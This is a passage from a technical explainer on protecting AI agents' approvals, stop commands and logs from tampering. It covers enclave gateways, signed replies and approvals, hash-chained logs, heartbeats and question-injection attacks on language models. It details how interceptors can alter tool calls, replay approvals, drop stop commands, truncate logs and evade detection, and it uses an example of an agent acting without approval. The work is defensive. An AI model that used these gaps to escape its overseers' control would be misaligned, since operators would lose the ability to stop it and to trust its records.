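The measurement reveals a modified program, and the random number prevents the host from reusing old evidence. If the evidence did not include the hash of the certificate for the current TLS connection, the host could accept the client's connection itself and pass along genuine evidence from an enclave elsewhere.

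AEGIS checks the evidence before the client sends anything confidential. Some other enclave gateways let the client verify it only after receiving a reply, by which time a dishonest host could already have read the prompt. AEGIS also protects each piece of a reply as it arrives, which is useful because some agents begin to act before the reply is complete.

### What AEGIS achieves and what it leaves exposed

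The trusted program that handles the traffic is 851 lines long. Using a broader count, Xie and colleagues put it at 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source alternative at 10,434. A short program is easier to review, but it still needs review. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Two misses in such a small program suggest that a company shouldn't rely on one AI review.

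In tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described: altering tool calls, substituting a malicious software package, doing either of these only under certain conditions, and stealing secrets. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave, so the enclave accounted for about two milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, which is still short compared with the roughly one second the model took to answer.

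AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest. If the provider leaks prompts, as Dragos found some doing, or the model itself produces a harmful tool call, the enclave will still pass everything along. AEGIS also depends on secure hardware. Researchers have broken other enclaves through side channels, such as memory access patterns that reveal what a protected program is doing. Xie and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis. The enclave accepts any valid public certificate for the provider's name, so an attacker with a wrongly issued certificate could impersonate the provider.

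The host can see the size and timing of messages, the account, the provider and the number of tokens. This may reveal the topic or even some of the words, as it may to an eavesdropper on the network. The host is better placed than most eavesdroppers because all the traffic passes through it and it can send test prompts to learn the patterns. AEGIS doesn't pad messages to disguise their size. It also repackages replies on the way to the client, which removes any padding the provider applied to the encrypted connection. The host can still block or delay traffic, so a stop command shouldn't depend on the host.

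AEGIS is also difficult to use for oversight because it keeps its trusted program small by leaving out logging, redaction and the blocking of tool calls. A company that used its gateway to supervise agents would have to do these things on the agent's machine, or put the monitoring software in the enclave and have a much larger program to review. AEGIS is therefore less useful to a company whose own staff run the gateway to read the traffic than to one that wants an outside firm to route its traffic without reading it.

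### Replies signed by the provider

A gateway could continue to read the traffic but lose the power to change it unnoticed if the provider signed its replies. Signing the entire reply is impractical, because honest gateways often reorder fields or change the spacing, and either would invalidate the signature. Luo and colleagues propose a scheme called sign-c, in which the provider converts the tool calls to a standard form and signs only those:

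signature = sign(provider's private key, standard form(tool calls))

A small program beside the agent converts the received tool calls in the same way and checks the signature before the agent acts. It also requires a signature on every reply from that provider, so a gateway can't avoid the check by removing the signature. In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and none of the 694 genuine replies. It added about three milliseconds to model calls that typically took nearly 18 seconds.

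However, those tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not streamed replies or conversion between providers' formats. The scheme also leaves the ordinary text unsigned, so a gateway could change the explanation that an operator reads before approving a correctly signed tool call. The client must get the provider's public key by a route the gateway doesn't control, or the gateway could supply its own key.

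Guan's AEX covers more. The signature ties a complete reply to the request that produced it, and a gateway with permission to redact or rewrite something signs a receipt for the change. For a streamed reply, AEX computes a running hash:

new hash = hash(previous hash ‖ hash(position ‖ piece of the reply))

The calculation starts from the request, so removing, altering or reordering a piece changes the final result. The last piece must carry a signature, so the client can tell if the gateway has cut the reply short. The receipts would suit a monitoring proxy because an operator could distinguish a permitted redaction from tampering. They show who made a change but not whether it was reasonable. A valid signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a particular model wrote it.

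The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider enforced this kind of integrity between the model and the client. Luo and colleagues had to put the signing software on a gateway they ran themselves, and Guan tested a prototype in a simulated setting. AEGIS requires nothing new from the provider, so a gateway company could adopt it sooner. Signing an operator's commands to an agent is a separate measure that doesn't depend on the AI provider.

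### Doing without the gateway

The simplest way to stop a gateway from tampering is to connect the agent directly to the provider. The agent then checks the provider's certificate itself, so no intermediary can read the messages. But the company loses central keys, a single bill, automatic switching between providers, and the independent record a monitoring proxy would have made.

| Arrangement | Can the gateway's owner read the content? | Can the owner change tool calls unnoticed? | Main drawback |
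|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gateway | Yes | Yes | The company has to trust the owner |
| Replies signed by the provider | Yes, unless the client and provider add further encryption | No | Providers have to take part |
| AEGIS | No, but sizes and timing remain visible | No | The gateway can't monitor content, and somebody has to review its code |
| Direct connection | No gateway | No gateway | The company loses central control and monitoring |

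A direct connection is probably the best choice for a company with one agent and one provider, if a separate program on the agent's machine records what the agent does. A company with many agents may want a gateway, but it can run the software itself and connect from there straight to each provider, which removes the outside owner from the path. The company has to keep the gateway's software up to date, check where each update came from, and limit who can log in to the machine, because an intruder there could read and rewrite every agent's traffic.

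## Keeping approvals, stop commands and logs intact

An approval often passes through other systems after it reaches the console. Suppose the shop's console puts each decision in a queue, and a separate deployment service collects it and releases the new checkout page if it was approved. TLS can protect each connection between the browser, the console, the queue and the deployment service. But the console and the queue each decrypt the message and encrypt it again, as a gateway does. Someone who controls the queue can therefore change "refuse" to "approve" while every connection passes its checks.

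The solution is to sign the message as well as protect the connections. If the operator's device signs the decision, the deployment service can verify it no matter how many systems have handled it. TLS is still necessary because signing doesn't hide the message, and an attacker who copies a signed message may try to use it again.

### What each kind of message needs

Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, list replaying, inserting, deleting and modifying messages as separate attacks. The harm depends on the message. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message*, part of a catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, distinguishes reports, which describe the state of a system, from commands, which tell it what to do. False reports can make a failing system look normal or lead staff to respond to a problem that doesn't exist.

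| Message | What matters most | If an attacker changes it | If an attacker deletes or delays it | If an attacker replays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity record | Completeness | A failed test looks like a pass | The operator never learns of the failure | Last week's clean results hide today's |
| Alert | Prompt delivery | A serious warning looks minor | The operator acts too late or not at all | False alarms teach operators to ignore real ones |
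| Approval | An exact match with the action | The agent gets permission for something the operator never saw | The work waits | One decision permits several actions |
| Permission change | Correct order | The agent gets more access than intended | A permission that the company has withdrawn stays in force | An old, wider permission comes back |
| Stop command | Prompt delivery | The wrong agent stops | The agent carries on | The agent stops when it should be working |

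Deleting an approval does little harm if the agent can't proceed without one. But some systems proceed unless the operator objects within a set time, so an attacker can get an action through by discarding the objection. A company that worries about interception should avoid this design for anything important.

### A signed approval, step by step

At 14:00 the operator approves version 2.4, and their device signs five pieces of information:

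approval = agent ‖ H(action) ‖ decision ‖ counter ‖ expiry

signature = sign(operator's private key, approval)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The action is a full description of what will happen, including the release's files, its settings and the server it will run on. The agent is "checkout agent", the decision is "approve", the counter is 57 and the approval expires at 14:10. Before releasing anything, the deployment service checks that:

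1. the signature matches the public key of an operator who may approve releases;
2. the approval names the agent that made the request;
3. the hash matches the action the service is about to carry out, which it computes for itself from the files and settings it has received;
4. the decision is "approve";
5. the counter is higher than the last one it accepted from this operator;
6. the expiry time hasn't passed.

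If everything is in order, the service stores 57 as the latest counter and then starts the release. The table shows what happens when an attacker interferes.

| What the attacker does | Signature | Action hash | Counter | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds malicious code to version 2.4 | Valid | **Doesn't match** | New | In time |
| Adds the code and puts its hash in the approval | **Invalid** | Matches | New | In time |
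| Resends the approval at 14:05, after the release | Valid | Matches | **Already used** | In time |
| Holds the original approval back until 16:00 | Valid | Matches | New | **Too late** |

Resending the approval can do harm even after version 2.4 is live. Suppose the company found a serious fault at 14:03 and went back to version 2.3. Without the counter, the attacker could use the old approval to restore version 2.4 and its fault. The counter doesn't stop the delayed approval, because the service has not yet received number 57, so the approval also needs an expiry time.

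A counter causes problems when approvals arrive out of order. If the operator signs approvals 57 and 58 and the second arrives first, the service will reject the first. The service could instead give each approval a random number and store every number it has accepted until the approval expires. Either method requires the service to keep a record, whereas checking a signature does not, as *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out. If an administrator restores the service from yesterday's backup, it may lose the record of which approvals have been used. That record should therefore be kept apart from anything that staff routinely roll back, and if several servers accept approvals, they must share it.

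For permission changes, it also helps to write commands that are safe to repeat, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends as a defence against replay. "Set the spending limit to £500" has the same effect however often it arrives, unlike "raise the limit by £100". The command still needs a counter, because an attacker could resend it after the company has lowered the limit to £200.

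### How well this works in practice

*ZeroGate* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, implements a signed approval much like this one. It hashes the approval with SHA-256 and digitally signs the hash. Before hashing, it puts the fields in a fixed order so that two programs describing the same action get the same hash.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a similar system that uses an ordinary passkey. The passkey signs a challenge computed partly from the hash of the action, so the same signature also approves the action. The system then carries out the copy of the action it stored when it asked for approval. If the agent sends a changed version, the system refuses it and runs nothing. In 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers, attempts to substitute another action or reuse an approval always succeeded when the approval named only the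 session, and never succeeded when it named the exact action and worked only once.

Many products don't yet do this. Kodathala and colleagues also examined how popular software for running agents handles approvals. Of the eight cases where they could measure the link between approval and action, only three fully protected it. In five cases, an approval worked a second time after somebody rolled back the agent's state, which is the same problem that backups raise. The tests covered the software's built-in approval step, to which a company could add its own protection.

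### HTTP Message Signatures

A company can sign web requests and replies using an existing standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024). The sender chooses which parts to sign, such as the destination address and a hash of the content. The signature can also cover its creation time, an expiry time, a single-use number and the name of the signing key. The agent's identity, the action hash and the decision would go in the content. Both ends convert the signed parts to a standard form, so many harmless changes by intermediaries don't invalidate the signature.

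The freedom to choose what to sign is also the main risk, because an attacker can change anything the sender left unsigned. If the signature covers the content but not the destination, an attacker could redirect an approval from the test server to the live one. The receiver should decide in advance which parts must be signed and reject any message in which one of them is unsigned.

The signature covers the content's hash, sent in a field called Content-Digest, rather than the content itself. If an attacker replaces the content but leaves that field alone, the signature will still be valid. The receiver therefore has to hash the content it receives and compare the result with the field. Backman and colleagues also advise testing the receiver with both valid and invalid signatures, in case a developer has left the checks turned off.

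Signed replies are useful for stop commands. An operator who presses "stop" needs to know that the agent has stopped, but an attacker could discard the command and send back a copy of an earlier confirmation. The standard lets the sender of a reply include parts of the original request in its signature. If each stop command contains a new random number and the confirmation's signature covers that number, an old confirmation won't match.

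### A chain of hashes

Signing each record in a log shows who wrote it but doesn't show whether somebody has removed one. A hash chain links every entry to the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ m(i))

Here m(i) is entry number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's log has three entries:

- m(1): the agent requests approval to deploy version 2.4.
- m(2): the operator refuses.
- m(3): the agent edits the live checkout page without approval.

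The log also stores h(1), h(2) and h(3). If somebody deletes the refusal, an auditor who recalculates the chain goes straight from the first entry to the third and computes H(h(1) ‖ m(3)). This doesn't match the stored h(3), which is H(h(2) ‖ m(3)).

If somebody deletes the third entry and its hash instead, the auditor recalculates h(1) and h(2) and both are correct. The log looks exactly as it did before the agent edited the page. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain, so a log with the end cut off looks the same as one that was always shorter. An intruder with full control of the log can also delete the refusal and recalculate every later hash, leaving a chain with no errors.

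A checkpoint prevents both. At regular intervals the log server signs the number of entries, the latest hash and the time, and sends them to somebody else to keep:

checkpoint = sign(log server's private key, 3 ‖ h(3) ‖ time)

An auditor with this checkpoint knows that the log must have at least three entries and that its third hash must be h(3). The shortened log has only two entries, and the recalculated one has the wrong third hash. An intruder who steals the log server's key can sign a new checkpoint but can't change the one that somebody else holds.

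Entries written since the last checkpoint are still at risk. If the server sends a checkpoint every minute, an intruder can remove up to a minute of activity. An attacker on the network can also discard the checkpoints, so whoever keeps them should raise an alarm when one is late.

Who should keep the checkpoints depends on whom the company wants to convince. A separate department may be enough to catch an outside intruder. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the same organisation runs the log and everything around it, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. A regulator might reasonably want checkpoints from an outside timestamping service or a public log like those used for certificates. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier design by Kodathala, suggests either a log of this kind or storage that doesn't allow overwriting. It also builds its chain from hashes of the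 records' contents, so a company can later erase personal data without breaking the chain.

### Records that never reach the log

A hash chain protects only the records already in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, excludes completeness from its goals because it can't detect whether every event reaches it. This is a serious gap for oversight, since an attacker who discards a record before it arrives doesn't have to alter the log. Numbering records at their source reveals a missing one once a later one arrives, but it doesn't help if the agent's own software doesn't record an action.

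*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries into agents' records. A hash chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising because a false entry fits into the chain as well as a true one.

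The company therefore needs a second record that the agent can't write to. The web server could record every change to the checkout page, and a program could compare that record with the agent's log. If a change appears only in the server's record, the agent's log is incomplete or somebody else made the change. If it appears only in the agent's log, it may never have happened. Zhao gives the example of an email server that lists four messages from an agent's account when the agent's signed log contains three. The signatures are all valid, but they can't show whether the agent or a person with access to the account sent the fourth message.

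### When a stop command doesn't arrive

An attacker on the network path can discard even a validly signed stop command, because cryptography can't guarantee delivery. But the company can make sure the agent doesn't run for long without hearing from its supervisors.

A heartbeat is a short message sent at regular intervals to show that a link still works. Suppose the console sends one every 10 seconds, and a control program beside the agent puts it on hold after three missed heartbeats. The agent takes two actions a second. A heartbeat arrives at 14:00:00, and an attacker cuts the link a moment later. The heartbeats due at 14:00:10, 14:00:20 and 14:00:30 don't arrive, so the hold begins about 30 seconds after the cut:

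10 seconds × 3 misses × 2 actions per second = 60 actions

If the attacker cuts the link just before a heartbeat is due, the agent has only about 20 seconds, enough for about 40 actions. The worst case is therefore roughly 60 actions, and the company has to decide whether it could tolerate the 60 most harmful actions the agent can take. Anthropic's remote sessions time out after about ten minutes, which would allow about 1,200 actions at the same speed.

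Sending a heartbeat every two seconds would reduce the 60 actions to 12, but a six-second Wi-Fi failure would then stop the agent. Acting on fewer misses would also cause more false holds. If 1% of heartbeats fail to arrive, independently of each other, three in a row will go missing about once in a million heartbeats. At 8,640 heartbeats a day, that is one false hold roughly every four months. A hold after a single miss would stop the agent about 86 times a day. Real failures tend to come in bursts, so the three-miss rule will cause false holds more often than this.

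A limit on actions is often better than a limit on time, because a faster agent can do more damage in the same time. Each heartbeat could permit the agent to take 20 more actions, after which it must wait for the next heartbeat. Irreversible actions should need separate approval anyway, so that the agent can't take them between heartbeats.

The heartbeats need signatures and counters, or an attacker could forge them or replay old ones. They also shouldn't be separate from the stop command, because an intermediary that decrypts the traffic could then forward every heartbeat and discard only the command to stop. A safer heartbeat contains a signed permission, such as "the checkout agent may continue until 14:00:30". To stop the agent, the console sends no more permissions, and an attacker who discards messages only makes the agent stop sooner.

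This protects the link between the console and the agent. If the attacker instead blocks the operator's link to the console, the console won't receive the stop command and will keep renewing the permission. The operator's app should show a clear warning when it receives no signed confirmation, and the operator needs another way to reach the console, such as a phone on a mobile network. For a risky task, the company could require the operator's own device to renew the permission, but the agent would then stop whenever the operator's laptop went to sleep.

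### Should the agent stop when the link is lost?

The case for stopping when the link drops is that people can't oversee an agent they can't reach. If the agent continues, an attacker can keep anyone from stopping it by cutting the link. During an outage, the operator also can't tell an attack from an ordinary network failure. In the running example, stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than continuing during an attack, because customers can keep using the old checkout page while version 2.4 waits.

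On the other hand, a rule that always stops the agent lets anyone who can interrupt the network turn the agent off. This matters most when the agent does something protective. If an agent blocks fraudulent payments, a criminal could cut its link before starting the fraud. Stopping halfway through a task can also do damage. An agent moving customer records between two databases might leave some in both and others in neither. If false holds happen every week, staff will be tempted to turn the heartbeat off.

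I think most agents should stop by default when the link is interrupted. The control program can let the agent finish or reverse its current step within a fixed number of actions, and refuse anything new. A protective agent could continue with a short list of actions the company approved in advance, such as blocking payments, but not lift any existing block. When the link returns, the agent should report what it did and wait for fresh permission. It should also discard approvals that expired in the meantime, since the operator gave them before the interruption and may have changed their mind.

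### When the screen shows something else

A signature proves that the operator's key signed a particular message, but the operator relies on the screen to know what that message contains. An attacker who can change the console's web page could display "deploy version 2.4" while asking the operator's device to sign the hash of something else. The resulting signature would be valid and would pass every check at the deployment service. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because it signs the challenge without showing the operator what the challenge contains.

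Thieves used this weakness to steal $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose web page Bybit used to approve transfers, and then changed the page's code. The page showed Bybit's staff a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets, and they approved it without checking the full details on the hardware devices that held their keys. The transaction they actually signed gave the thieves control of the funds.

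NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that Bybit required at least three people to sign. All of them relied on the same altered page, so requiring more signatures adds little protection against this attack unless the signers use different software to see what they are signing. The thieves changed the page at its source rather than intercepting traffic, but an intermediary with a trusted certificate could achieve the same result by changing a console's page on its way to the operator.

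One remedy is an independent display. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends computing the transaction's hash on a separate, secure workstation and comparing it byte by byte with the one on the hardware device. This is a lot to ask of an operator who approves several releases a day, because a SHA-256 hash usually appears as 64 characters and people are bad at comparing such strings. Showing only the first eight characters would make the comparison easier, but an attacker could then vary a malicious release until those eight matched. That takes about four billion attempts, which modern hardware can easily perform.

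Operators have less work to do if a second device receives the full action by another route, displays it, calculates the hash itself and signs the result. The operator then reads a description instead of comparing characters, and the device can sign only what it has displayed. The company has to supply and maintain the device and its app, and operators have to carry it. Nobody can review thousands of lines of code on a phone, so the operator can realistically check only the version number, the destination and whether the hash matches the one from the system that built the release.

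Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the source of the displayed text matters. In their tests, the approver saw either a dishonest agent's own description of its request or one that trusted software had produced from the actual request. A simulated approver that compared the description with the task let through 54% of attacks with the agent's description and 3% with the trusted one. Fifteen current language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the trusted one.

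The trusted description also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests. That figure would be about 2% without the refusals caused by placeholder text in the test messages. A second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the same computer, but no test tampered with that computer's display, which is what a second device is meant to protect against. The study included no human approvers, so it can't show how often a tired operator would notice a wrong recipient.

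Even with a perfect display, the operator may not understand the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that more cryptography can't solve this problem, particularly when a person approves a broad goal and the agent chooses the steps. This is a good reason to ask operators to approve specific actions, provided there are few enough to read properly.

### Questions altered on the way to a language model

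When operators ask an AI assistant about their logs, an intermediary could also change the question before it reaches the model. The operator would still see their original question on the screen, followed by a fluent answer to a different one. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this leads to a wrong answer and whether the model's uncertainty could serve as a warning.

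The researchers tested seven models on 3,000 factual questions from three public collections. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it normally answered correctly, then altered them in three ways. Adding an instruction to answer wrongly produced wrong answers 55.3% of the time on average, compared with 42.9% for adding a false statement about the topic and 26.3% for adding an unrelated statement. GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable to the instruction, with 85.3% wrong answers. The researchers suggest that training a model to follow instructions well may make it easier to mislead in this way.

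A language model chooses each word from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The model is in a sense confident when one candidate is much more probable than the rest, and uncertain when several have similar probabilities. The researchers asked each question ten times, calculated three measures of uncertainty from these probabilities, and trained classifiers to separate altered questions from unaltered ones. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen altered question a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, which would be 50% if the classifier were guessing.

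| What the classifier had to detect | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| An added instruction to answer wrongly | 95% |
| An added false statement | 87% |
| An added unrelated statement | 89% |
| Any of the three | 59% |

The last row is the most relevant to a real operator, who doesn't know which alteration to expect, and its 59% is not much better than guessing. Even the higher scores may overstate how well the classifiers detect alterations. The unaltered examples included only questions the model had answered correctly, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers, whatever caused them. An attacker could also choose wording that leaves the model more confident. In a further test, a milder instruction produced fewer wrong answers but also less uncertainty, and the researchers didn't test their classifiers on it.

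The models are now old, and they gave answers of one to three words, whereas an assistant explaining a failed deployment would write several paragraphs. Asking every question ten times would also be slow and expensive. Uncertainty might still be a useful extra warning where nothing better is available, but a signature covering the question would reveal any alteration, including one that leaves the model completely confident. The AI provider would have to check that signature, or sign a reply tied to the question it received, as in Guan's scheme for gateways.
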